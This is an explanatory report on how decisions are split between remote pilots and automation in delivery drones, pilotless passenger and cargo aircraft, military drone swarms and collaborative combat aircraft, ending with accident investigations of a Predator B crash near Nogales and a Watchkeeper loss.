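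The pilot may act at any stage and must act at red. UPS counts the drone as clear if the other aircraft is at least 2,000 feet away horizontally or 250 feet vertically. The drone cruises at about 275 feet, so a light aircraft passing overhead at 500 feet would be too close. Holding or reversing might keep the drone 2,000 feet away, and landing would increase the vertical separation. The pilot cannot order a left or right turn.

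The drone also makes some decisions without the pilot. Its fault-detection system opens a parachute when the drone can no longer fly safely. The parachute opens too if the drone leaves its permitted area. If the main flight computer fails and contact is lost for a set time, the drone flies to the nearest safety zone and lands.

The FAA later allowed Wing to fly beyond visual line of sight for the same reasons it gave in the UPS exemption, but changed some of the conditions, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*.

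### Which decisions each company hands over

The companies differ most in how they avoid crewed aircraft. UPS replaced human observers with a radar that alerts a pilot. In 2023, Amazon asked the FAA to let its drones keep clear of other aircraft using their own detect-and-avoid system (FAA, *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Amazon Prime Air*, 2023). The FAA agreed. Remote pilots now oversee the aircraft while the onboard system does most of the detecting and avoiding, according to Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*.

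One of the 95 conditions on Zipline's US approval for its long-range Sparrow drone requires the pilot in command to steer the drone well clear of crewed aircraft and other drones, FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reported. This makes the pilot responsible for avoidance, but a pilot with dozens of drones would have to leave nearly all of the steering to software, so a legal duty is a poor guide to who makes the decision.

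| Decision | Who does what | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding crewed aircraft, UPS | Radar raises an alert and the pilot picks a command | Collaborative |
| Avoiding crewed aircraft, Zipline's Sparrow | The pilot is responsible | Collaborative or supervised automatic, depending on how much the software does |
| Avoiding crewed aircraft, Amazon | The drone does most of the work and the pilot oversees it | Supervised automatic with enough warning, otherwise fully autonomous |
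| Avoiding other companies' drones, Wing and Flytrex | Software changes the route in advance | Supervised automatic |
| Choosing a route, Wing | Software plans each flight | Supervised automatic |
| Choosing a route, UPS | People plan it beforehand and the crew cannot change it | Human, before the flight |
| Pausing deliveries for weather, Wing | Weather reports inform the pilot, who decides | Collaborative |
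| Opening the parachute, UPS | The drone detects that it can't fly safely | Fully autonomous |
| Responding to a lost link, all | The drone follows a stored procedure | Fully autonomous |

The UPS route does not fit any of the three kinds, because a human plans it and the machine only follows it. The supervisor may also have less freedom than under Wing's automatic planning, since a UPS pilot who spots a better route cannot use it.

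Companies sometimes describe their aircraft as more independent than this division suggests. A footnote in ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) calls the MK30 "independently safe". The only support it gives is a mention of backup systems and detect-and-avoid technology, and Amazon still employs remote pilots.

### How many aircraft one pilot may oversee

Regulators have given the same company very different limits on how many drones one pilot may fly at once. One FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) let a Wing pilot fly up to 50 between May and August 2025, but only in areas closed to outsiders. Another *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) raised the number to 100 from September 2025. Zipline's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows only ten at two sites. Wing's limit in Australia is 50, according to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*.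 In slides for a meeting of the UN's civil aviation agency, Zipline (2026) listed 100 drones per pilot among its key approvals but did not name the regulator.

| Approval | Drones per pilot | Paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight? |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, US waiver, May to August 2025 | 50 | No |
| Wing, US waiver, September 2025 to September 2029 | 100 | No |
| Wing, US air-carrier approval, 2026 | 32 | Yes |
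| Wing, Australia | 50 | Yes |
| Zipline, US waiver, November 2025 to July 2027 | 10 | No |
| Zipline, approval listed in May 2026 | 100 | Not stated |

The limit for Wing's US deliveries is 32 drones, as Raju's slides showed, not 100. A pilot flying 100 drones under the waiver also needs enough visual observers on duty to watch the sky for at least two miles around each drone, and the observers must be able to talk to the pilot at all times.

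The FAA also requires the pilot's display to show eight readings for each drone, including its height, speed, battery condition and signal strength. With 100 drones, that makes 800 readings, more than anyone could track, so the pilot depends on the alerts the FAA requires for poor performance, a lost link, an intruding aircraft or a drone leaving its permitted area.

Moving a pilot off site can increase the number of people per drone. UPS gave the example of a route that needed a pilot and two observers. With the pilot in Kentucky, the route would need three observers, unless the radar replaced the observers. Even with the radar, UPS planned to start with one drone per pilot and two ground crew for each pilot on some routes.

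The ratio of drones to pilots also depends on whether a company counts only the drones in the air or all the drones it has installed. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has an FAA waiver that allows six drones in the air per pilot. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reported the company's claim that this would support at least 18 installed drones per pilot, because each drone flies for up to eight hours a day. But keeping six drones in the air around the clock takes three pilots working eight-hour shifts, so 18 installed drones would mean six for each pilot employed.

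### How many one pilot does oversee

Figures for how many drones one person supervises in practice are harder to find than the permitted limits. Wischnewsky watches up to ten at once, and NASA's Chancey and Politowicz noted that Zipline had used one person to supervise 24.

Zipline's totals suggest that a pilot would rarely have 100 drones to watch. By May 2026 the company had flown more than 130 million miles and made 2.3 million deliveries, or about 57 miles per delivery. If its drones average 60 miles an hour, each delivery takes nearly an hour of flying. At 3,000 deliveries a day, an average of about 120 drones would be in the air at once, spread over seven countries. A pilot with 100 of them would be watching most of the company's traffic worldwide. Traffic is heavier at some times of day, but Zipline's newer drones make much shorter trips, which would lower the average number in the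 air.

That could change quickly in Arizona. Zipline wants to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026). If each flight took 15 minutes, the drones would fly 32,500 hours a day. With one pilot for every 100 drones in the air, Zipline would need about 41 eight-hour pilot shifts a day, compared with about 127 at Wing's ratio of 32 drones per pilot and more than 4,000 at one drone per pilot. Zipline therefore has a strong financial reason to want many drones per pilot, and in its slides it asks regulators for flexibility on "human roles and supervision".

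Amazon limits how many drones each launch site can fly at once. Its operations manager in Baton Rouge said that the site holds 20 drones and can fly ten at a time, according to DroneXL's profile *Amazon Prime Air* (2026). The profile doesn't give the number of drones per pilot. If each site has one pilot, that pilot supervises at most ten drones in flight, but a pilot responsible for several sites could supervise many more.

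Amazon is also permitted to fly far more than it has in the past. DroneXL counts 40,000 authorised flights a day across all sites. In August 2026 Amazon reported a total of just over 70,000 flights, which would take less than two days at the authorised rate.

### How often people step in

The most useful single number would be how often supervisors intervene per flight or flight hour, but several obvious sources omit it. Zipline's slides give totals for deliveries, miles and injuries. Amazon's August announcement gave the number of flights and reported two encounters in which a drone's detect-and-avoid system responded to a crewed aircraft. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) required Wing, under *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operation Near People and Over Populous Areas* (2024), to keep monthly records of every incident and accident, with causes and corrective actions, but not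 of interventions that prevented an accident.

This rate would show what kind of job the supervisor has. If a pilot has 100 drones in the air at a time and each flight takes 15 minutes, the pilot supervises 400 flights an hour.

| One intervention per | Average time between interventions |
|---|---|
| 100 flights | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 flights | 2.5 hours |
| 10,000 flights | 25 hours, or about three shifts |
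| 100,000 flights | 250 hours, or about 31 shifts |

At one intervention per 100 flights, the pilot is often busy, and two drones may well need help at once. At one per 100,000 flights, a pilot working 1,600 hours a year would intervene about six times, and Bainbridge's warnings about lost skills and attention would apply. These jobs need quite different training and staffing, even though both could be accurately described as supervising 100 highly automated drones.

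The rate would also cap how many accidents supervisors could be preventing by stepping in. If they recall one flight in 100,000, those recalls cannot prevent more than one crash per 100,000 flights. (A command that pauses the whole fleet affects many flights at once, so an operator should report it separately.)

An intervention is not always easy to recognise. In September 2026 two Amazon drones made unplanned landings on grass, one beside a road in Baton Rouge and the other at a workplace in Waco. Amazon has not said what triggered either landing, according to DroneXL, so outsiders can't tell whether a pilot or the software made the decision. Companies would also have to agree on whether it counts as an intervention when a pilot looks into an alert and decides to do nothing. That may be the supervisor's most common decision, and it doesn't change the drone's route.

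A raw count would not distinguish rescues from mistakes, so operators should also record what the pilot saw and what the software was about to do. Even without those details, the count would be a big improvement, and it should be easy to produce because the control system already has to transmit every command.

### Pilotless aircraft for passengers and cargo

A loaded cargo plane cannot come down in a tree like a small delivery drone. It needs a runway or a long, empty field.

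China has gone furthest in allowing pilotless aircraft to carry passengers. EHang's EH216-S is an electric multicopter with two passenger seats and no pilot. China's aviation regulator certified its design in October 2023 and in March 2025 licensed two companies to operate it commercially, starting with sightseeing. The aircraft flies a route people set in advance, while staff at a ground control centre watch and can intervene. Passengers have no flight controls, so by the definitions used for delivery drones, most decisions during the flight count as supervised automatic.

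A short sightseeing route suits this arrangement because the operator can survey every possible landing place, fly only in suitable weather and keep other aircraft away. Experience on such routes may not apply to an air taxi that crosses a city between busy airports.

Wisk plans such a taxi for the US. Its passengers would have no controls either, but its supervisors would have to talk to air traffic controllers, as they did in the simulation with NASA. When a controller tells the aircraft to turn, the supervisor has to understand the instruction, decide whether it is safe and pass it to the computer. The turn is therefore a collaborative decision, even though the computer does all the flying.

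Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that many cargo airlines use. In November 2023 it flew one with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. The automation covers taxiing, take-off and landing, so the remote pilot mainly approves or changes the flight plan and talks to air traffic controllers.

Elroy Air is building a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off vertically. According to AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted EVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026), the company, the FAA and the state of Louisiana finished demonstrating remotely piloted cargo flight at the end of August 2026. The label "remotely piloted" mainly identifies who is in charge, though it sounds more hands-on than "autonomous". A remote pilot may steer the aircraft throughout or only press a button to start the mission.

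In all four cases, a person on the ground has the authority to intervene, but how often they have to use it varies. On a normal day, EHang's staff don't need to change the preset route, while Wisk's supervisors and the remote pilots of cargo planes would have to respond to air traffic controllers on every flight through busy airspace.

### From one drone to dozens

In 2019, Flytrex had one person for every drone, Mims (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected one person to eventually manage a dozen. But he thought that for at least another decade, a human would have to pay attention the entire time each drone was in the air, because of "a really long tail of really weird situations".

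Seven years later, Wischnewsky supervises up to ten drones, close to Bash's dozen. He may not pay attention to each of them the entire time, since dividing his attention equally among ten would leave six seconds a minute for each. Bash was probably right that a human would still be needed for odd situations, but software now has to notice most of those situations first.

The number of drones each pilot may supervise has also risen. The Australian company Swoop Aero gained approval for up to five per pilot at a remote operations centre in Melbourne, according to ZDNet's *Swoop Aero gets green light from Australian aviation authority for drone centre*. Matternet applied for three drones per pilot in the US in about 2021 and two years later received a waiver for 20, its chief executive told DroneDJ (2023). The same article cites a McKinsey estimate that drone delivery needs about 20 drones per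 pilot to compete with other transport. By 2025 and 2026, Wing and Zipline had approvals for between 32 and 100 drones per pilot.

Yet a higher limit doesn't always change practice. A few months after Matternet announced its waiver for 20 drones per pilot, UPS planned to use the same drone model and Matternet's control software with one drone per pilot. The companies were operating under different kinds of approval, so UPS was not necessarily being too cautious. But using the highest permitted ratio each year to measure industry practice would have overstated UPS's planned ratio by a factor of 20.

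Much of the human work in commercial drone operations now takes place before the flight. A decade ago, as Blanks describes it, the operator stood outside in a high-visibility vest, watching the sky and working the joysticks. Under Wing's waiver for up to 100 drones, the remote pilot must survey each site, check the radio signal along the entire route and complete a written risk assessment. At UPS, planners choose the routes and ground crews inspect the drones.

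Other people are responsible for the fleet without watching any particular drone. UPS planned for supervisors who could oversee several remote pilots and help them when needed. Each FAA waiver names a "Responsible Person" at the company, who is directly responsible for the safety of the operation and must make sure that pilots follow the waiver's conditions. This person can influence thousands of flights by changing the operations manual or the training, but probably could not stop a drone about to hit a crane.

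Automation has therefore removed fewer people than the pilot ratio suggests. It has also spread human decisions over more time, from a planner who approves a route months ahead to an investigator who works out why a flight failed. The people on duty make only some of those decisions, so removing them would still leave humans in the operation, but nobody could respond during a flight to something the planners did not foresee.

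### What company figures leave out

Zipline reports no injuries or deaths in more than 2.3 million flights. If nothing about the flights changed, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of flights with an injury is below about 1.3 per million (3 ÷ 2.3 million). Every part of the operation contributed to this record, including the parachutes, the choice of routes and the supervisors, so it cannot show how much of the safety came from the supervisors.

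Companies also choose where and when to fly. Regulators restricted an early Amazon exemption to sparsely populated areas, as PaxEx.Aero noted. *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a small delivery network can pick favourable places and predictable routes, but that this becomes harder as the network grows. Uber and Zipline want to reach a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, so they will have to deliver to more apartment blocks and awkward yards. A low intervention rate in a quiet suburb is weak evidence of how often people would need to intervene at those sites.

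Weather makes flight statistics harder to interpret because supervisors help decide which flights take place. When a pilot pauses deliveries before a storm, the statistics leave out the dangerous flights that would have happened. A fleet with cautious pilots would then have very few interventions, which would make its automation seem excellent. Operators should count cancelled and delayed launches as well as flights.

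Many totals cannot be converted into incident rates because they lack a usable denominator. Amazon did not state the period, the countries or the types of flight behind its figure of 70,000, so DroneXL declined to calculate an incident rate from it. The two detect-and-avoid encounters would amount to one per 35,000 flights only if both numbers cover the same flights, and nobody outside Amazon knows whether they do. The monthly records that CASA required did not have to include the number of flights. Flight hours would often be a better denominator than flights, since a long flight gives more time for something to go wrong.

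The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of an unsupervised fleet for comparison. A large delivery company is unlikely to fly half its drones unsupervised to compare crash rates, and regulators probably wouldn't allow it. One partial substitute is available when a regulator raises the number of drones each person may supervise, as one did for Wing in Australia. The operator could then compare the same sites in similar weather before and after the change, though this would test only reduced supervision, not its absence.

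The other substitute is data on lost link, when a drone is out of contact. A large fleet should have many such periods, and operators could publish how many there were, how long they lasted and how they ended. These flights would not be typical, because a fault that breaks the link may also damage something else, and the drone usually goes home or lands instead of completing its delivery. But they are the closest thing to a record of what today's drones do when nobody can intervene.

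## How military uncrewed aircraft divide decisions

When a delivery drone loses its command link, it can usually abandon the delivery and fly home. Armed forces have to expect an enemy to break the link on purpose, so they have a strong reason to build aircraft that carry on when nobody can intervene. They also have to decide whether to use force, which no delivery company does.

### From two people per aircraft to one person for many

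The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) begins its history of military drones with the Kettering Bug, a pre-programmed aircraft from the First World War. People made every decision before launch and could not change any of them afterwards. Human control increased later, when radio allowed people on the ground to make decisions during the flight.

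The Predator and the larger Reaper each needed two people on the ground at a time, a pilot and a sensor operator. Mike Atwood of General Atomics, which makes both aircraft, told a US Air & Space Forces Association panel that the crew pointed the camera, studied the target, marked it with a laser and pulled the trigger, so a human was "constantly closing the loop". Moving the pilot to the ground made the flight safer for the pilot but did not save labour, since keeping one aircraft over one place around the clock would take six people a day in eight-hour shifts.

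The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to reverse this ratio with a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). DARPA says that in tests in Arizona in 2018, a human commander gave objectives to a team of up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft shared what they found, divided up the tasks and changed their plans when simulated threats appeared. They also kept working towards the commander's objectives when communications were down.

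A change of plan was a supervised automatic decision while the link worked, because the commander could veto it, but became fully autonomous without the link. The only human input left was the commander's earlier instructions about goals and limits, which therefore had to cover situations nobody had seen yet.

Atwood described a similar division in Skyborg, an Air Force programme that tested software for uncrewed wingmen. People set goals and constraints, such as where to search and where not to fly, and the software worked out how to meet them. In one test, an F-16 pilot sent commands to several drones that were tracking other fighters. When the F-16 ran low on fuel and left to meet a tanker, the drones kept tracking the target. The pilot then asked over the radio why it was necessary to come back. This anecdote comes from a manufacturer, but it shows how a supervisor can become less involved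 because the aircraft are performing well.

### One commander and more than 100 robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) used much larger groups of small drones and ground robots at US Army sites for training in urban combat. One team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. It ended up with 183 (139 multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots), according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a late field trial in which another team tested whether one operator could command more than 150.

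Nobody can steer that many vehicles. Julie Adams, who also led the study of Wing's pilots, compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, according to Oregon State University. The commander picks a "play" for a group of robots and makes minor adjustments to it, while software controls each vehicle.

Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes during the exercises. In the last exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles, researchers also estimated workload from body sensors. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) analysed the results. Adams explained in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders still completed their missions,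 often in difficult temperatures and wind.

Wing's pilots, by contrast, stayed well below overload with 76 simulated drones in the air, probably because they had far fewer decisions to make than an OFFSET commander, who had to keep choosing what groups of robots should do next.

Short spells of overload can also matter. If a commander is overloaded for three minutes five times in an hour, an urgent problem that arises at a random moment has a 25 per cent chance of falling in one of those spells. In OFFSET, the mission could still succeed if the commander missed the problem, because losing a few robots out of 100 need not stop the others. Completing the mission therefore shows that one person can direct a large group, but it is little evidence of how reliably that person would rescue a particular drone.

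Launch space, as well as supervision, limited the size of the swarm. The congestion study used a simulator to work out how to launch a larger swarm from a cramped area. The ratio of robots to commanders leaves out the other people needed to field the robots, just as delivery companies' pilot ratios leave out planners and ground crews.

### A supervisor in another cockpit

The US Air Force is now buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and can be directed by a fighter pilot in the air. This pilot is not on board the drone, but is flying another aircraft at the same time and may be under attack. The pilot can sense more of the surroundings than an operator in a ground station, but has much less attention to spare.

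In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave high-level tactical instructions to a single Anduril YFQ-44A, and the aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown alongside CCAs that summer without controlling them.

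The Air Force expects to move well beyond one drone per pilot. In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel said testing and simulation had shown that a single fighter could control more drones than previously thought, and with less sophisticated automation. The number of drones is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*, so outsiders can't check whether pilots kept up with their other work.

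| Programme | People and aircraft | What the person mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper | Two people for one aircraft | Fly, aim the sensors and release weapons |
| CODE | One commander for up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft | Set objectives before and during the mission |
| OFFSET | One commander for more than 100 drones and ground robots | Choose and adjust plays for groups |
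| CCA, October 2026 demonstration | One fighter pilot for one drone | Give tactical instructions while flying another aircraft |

In June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. It planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, plus another 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). Each company's drone had fired a missile at a digital target by the end of November. Both types are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, but the Air Force has promised only "limited details" about it, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire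 test with General Atomics* (2026).

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from much of the software that makes their decisions. In Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, an official named Helfrich distinguishes flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which carries out tactics and tasks. Six companies can compete to supply the mission software, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can replace this software without changing the flight controls, so a software update alone could alter which decisions the pilot makes.

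Pilots should have some say in such changes, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, as judged partly from their feedback. Pilots might reject software that repeatedly requires their approval, or software that acts without showing why. John Clark of Lockheed Martin told the AFA panel that early users of autonomous systems kept asking, "Why did the system do that?" He argued that pilots are too busy in the cockpit to work this out.

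Fighter pilots can keep their jobs while making fewer of the decisions. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) argues that uncrewed aircraft will not replace pilots any time soon, and that may well be right. But if one pilot directs four drones, software has to do most of what four other pilots would have done.

### Choosing between plans

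*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display that the German Aerospace Center designed with fighter pilots. It would keep some of those decisions shared between the pilot and a planning system. The system gathers information and proposes plans for all the aircraft. The pilot sets the objectives and priorities, watches progress, and can choose or adapt a plan.

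In one example, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when an air-defence system appears near the runway. The planning system detects that the current plan is likely to fail and offers two alternatives. The display shows all three plans side by side, and a map shows which drone would go to which target under the two plans selected. One plan might achieve more of the mission while another brings more drones home. The computer can estimate both outcomes, but the pilot decides how many drone losses the mission justifies, because that depends on priorities.

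A plan has far too many properties to show at once, so Ernst and colleagues arranged them in five levels:

1. The expected success of the whole mission.
2. How well the plan meets the objectives, and how risky it is.
3. Causes of good or bad scores, such as timing, use of resources and danger to the pilot's own aircraft.
4. Functions such as flight and weapon performance.
5. The condition of individual parts, such as an engine.

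The top three levels stay on the screen, and the pilot can open the others. Grey icons mean all is well, yellow icons mean a moderate problem, and red icons mean a serious one.

A single success score is quick to read, but it can hide the trade-off between success and risk that the pilot is supposed to judge. One sample plan meets 60 per cent of its objectives at 80 per cent risk, and the display shows an overall success rate of 40 per cent. That fits a simple average of 60 per cent success and 20 per cent safety. If the system scores plans this way, a plan that met every objective at maximum risk would get 50 per cent, and so would one that met no objectives in perfect safety. Whoever sets the formula decides how to weigh success against risk before the pilot sees any plan.

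Comparing plans also takes time. At 800 kilometres an hour, a drone covers more than four kilometres in the 20 seconds a pilot might spend on the choice. The software would need authority to avoid the new threat at once, and the pilot would choose the longer-term plan afterwards. Earlier studies with airline and drone pilots found that this style of display helped people spot faults accurately. Tests of the mission display with fighter pilots are still to come, so nobody yet knows whether pilots using it would choose better plans than the computer would alone.

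### When an enemy jams the link

Jamming the link, like losing it for any other reason, stops instructions from reaching the aircraft, which still has to hold a course, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and react to threats. Navigation and manoeuvre therefore become fully autonomous decisions, even if the designers would have preferred otherwise.

A decision to use force is different because it usually has a safe default, which is to hold fire when the aircraft cannot reach its supervisor. But the mission then fails, and an enemy who knows the rule has even more reason to jam the link. This gives commanders an incentive to authorize attacks in advance, perhaps by picking a target while the link still works and letting the aircraft finish the attack. A human has then chosen the target, but can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target after the link is lost.

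The war in Ukraine has tested this, because both sides jam drones heavily. Some drones use software to stay on course, or to keep following a target the operator selected, after the link fails. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes other drones that trail fibre-optic cables across Ukrainian fields. The cable carries the operator's instructions without a radio signal to jam, so the operator can keep making decisions until the end of the flight.

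Jamming therefore creates pressure for autonomy, although controlling the aircraft through a cable is another answer. A cable limits how far and how freely an aircraft can fly, so it is a poor solution for a jet or a swarm of 100 drones. Visser also mentions a remotely operated ground robot that held back Russian troops for several months, and Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian air-defence system that finds and tracks incoming drones by itself. Remote control evidently remains useful where the link holds, and automation takes over sooner where targets arrive too fast for a person to handle.

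### Human judgement over force

Visser, writing from within the Australian Defence Force, argues that a human must make the final decision to use force. Commanders' authority comes with responsibility, and someone has to answer for a strike that goes wrong. The laws of war also require commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and Visser doubts that AI can reliably do this without human oversight. Which target matters most may depend on politics and relations between countries, which a drone's sensors do not detect.

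One of Visser's hypothetical cases shows how hard this is to apply to uncrewed aircraft. Two F-35s lose most contact with headquarters on their way to a strike. Their pilots weigh the fuel, the threats and the risk to others, and decide to continue by a safer route. They can still make that judgement despite the jamming because they are on board, whereas a drone cut off in the same way would have only its instructions to follow.

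The usual objection, which Visser acknowledges, is that people are too slow and a force that waits for them may lose. Clark said at the AFA panel that adversaries may not hold back their own systems for ethical reasons. The argument about speed is strong for defence against an incoming missile, which may leave only seconds to act, but much weaker for an attack on an airfield, because the target will not move if a person takes ten minutes to decide.

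Even where a person must approve each use of force, the approval can become a formality. Suppose a commander has 200 aircraft and each sends a request for approval once every ten minutes. The commander then gets 20 requests a minute and has three seconds for each. NASA's remote pilots answered collision advisories about that fast, but only because the software had already prepared the manoeuvre. Three seconds might be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but not to judge whether the people in a picture are soldiers. Automation bias makes the commander even more likely to approve.

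An air force can measure whether commanders exercise judgement when they approve proposals. During exercises, it could insert proposals it knows to be wrong and compare how often commanders reject those with how often they reject good ones. If the rates are the same, commanders are not distinguishing good proposals from bad, and their approval only adds delay.

People can also decide in advance what the aircraft may do. Clark described software in which the user sets which decisions an aircraft may make by itself and which need a human, such as releasing a weapon. He wanted accountability to be traceable to the person who chose those settings. But that person may have chosen them hours earlier, without knowing what the aircraft would encounter.

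Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, propose stricter limits. In their system, AI models suggest actions, and separate software checks every consequential action against fixed rules and can block it. A person sets the goals, approves consequential actions and can override the system. It has coordinated simulated teams of up to 200 aircraft. Such rules work well for limits that are easy to specify, such as a minimum distance from another aircraft, but a rule that recognises when somebody is trying to surrender would be much harder to write.

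### US policy and the UN decision

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Grosvenor and colleagues note that national-security guidance from June 2026 also requires deployed AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A commander could satisfy these rules by setting narrow limits beforehand, so US policy leaves room for fully autonomous decisions.

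In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will keep command "at all times". In the same statement, General Dale White said that the aircraft can carry out the steps of firing autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These remarks are compatible if the pilot decides on each shot and the aircraft handles the details, but they would be much harder to reconcile if a pilot could authorise attacks on anything hostile in an area for the next hour. The operator also cannot literally keep command "at all times" if the link goes down, although the aircraft could still be barred from firing until the link is restored.

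Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

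### How much carries over to civil flight

Adams sees a civil use for the OFFSET result. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she says that drone delivery makes business sense at scale but will require one person to be responsible for many aircraft. OFFSET's outdoor tests with real machines support her on one important point, because they showed that one person can direct far more vehicles by commanding whole groups than by controlling each vehicle individually.

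Military missions can tolerate a much higher rate of loss than civilian flights. If one robot in 100 failed on each OFFSET mission, the commander might hardly notice. A delivery company that made 3,000 flights a day and lost one drone in 100 would have 30 crashes a day, many of them near homes. An air taxi service could not accept even a tiny fraction of that rate. The military trials also kept the public away. The CCAs fired their missiles in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert, and the OFFSET robots worked on Army training grounds.

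Civil operators also need a different kind of autonomy when the link fails, because a delivery drone only has to get home or land safely, while CODE's aircraft had to continue the mission. Military software that can navigate without outside help could make the return home more reliable, especially when satellite navigation fails too. A civil operator still has no reason to continue the delivery, because a late parcel does much less harm than a drone that flies on with a fault nobody can see.

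Secrecy limits what civil regulators can learn from the newest programmes. Regulators would need to know how often fighter pilots missed a drone's request or gave it a wrong instruction, but the Air Force will not even publish how many drones one pilot can direct. The older Predator and Reaper may be more useful to them, because investigators have published detailed accounts of what the crews saw and did before some crashes.

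## What accident investigations show about off-board operators

One such account concerns a Predator B, which the US Air Force calls the Reaper. It crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the pilot saw and did, in places to the second. Investigators can use that detail, but not fleet totals, to examine whether dividing the decision differently would have saved the aircraft.

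### One lever with two functions

The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel valve when the console was used to fly the aircraft, and the camera's iris when it was used to work the camera. The agent's lever usually sat in the middle position, which locked the iris. On the pilot's console, that position cut off the fuel.

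The pilot took control for the second time that night at 3 am, and his console froze shortly afterward. The station's log listed 16 such lockups in under five months. He moved control to the agent's console without using the checklist, which required him to match the levers first, and later said he had been in a hurry. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), control switched at 3:32:57, and an engine-out warning appeared four seconds later.

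The warning was on a crowded lower screen, and the station used the same tone for every fault. A technician thought the tone meant that the satellite link had dropped. The pilot noticed the aircraft losing height but didn't know why, and came to believe that the second console had frozen too. He and the technician shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route. Without engine power, it instead glided down until hills and the horizon blocked the radio signal, and nobody could regain contact.

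The second console worked throughout. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The aircraft could also restart its engine automatically, but only if the lever was in the running position and the backup satellite system was on. The lever was in the wrong position, and the aircraft had switched off the satellite system to save its battery.

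Software could have prevented the crash by blocking the transfer of control while the levers were in different positions, a change proposed afterwards. Starting the lost-link procedure before switching consoles might also have worked, because the engine was still running and a second, mobile ground station was ready for use. Having an instructor in the room might have helped too. The border agency had approved this pilot only on that condition, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. By the time the instructor arrived and saw that the controls were wrong, the link had been lost.

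In the 2021 Global Hawk crash, a pilot whose workstation had frozen lost the aircraft after leaving the link connected. At Nogales, cutting the link removed the last chance of restarting the engine. No simple rule about cutting the link would have suited both crews, so a supervisor needs to know what has failed before deciding whether to cut it.

### Overruling a correct decision

On 13 June 2018, a crew at West Wales Airport cut the engine of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, while it was automatically aborting a landing and climbing for another attempt. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues used the Defence Safety Authority's investigation to reconstruct the crew's thinking and look for lessons for ships controlled from shore. The researchers were from the University of Southampton and Thales, which makes the Watchkeeper.

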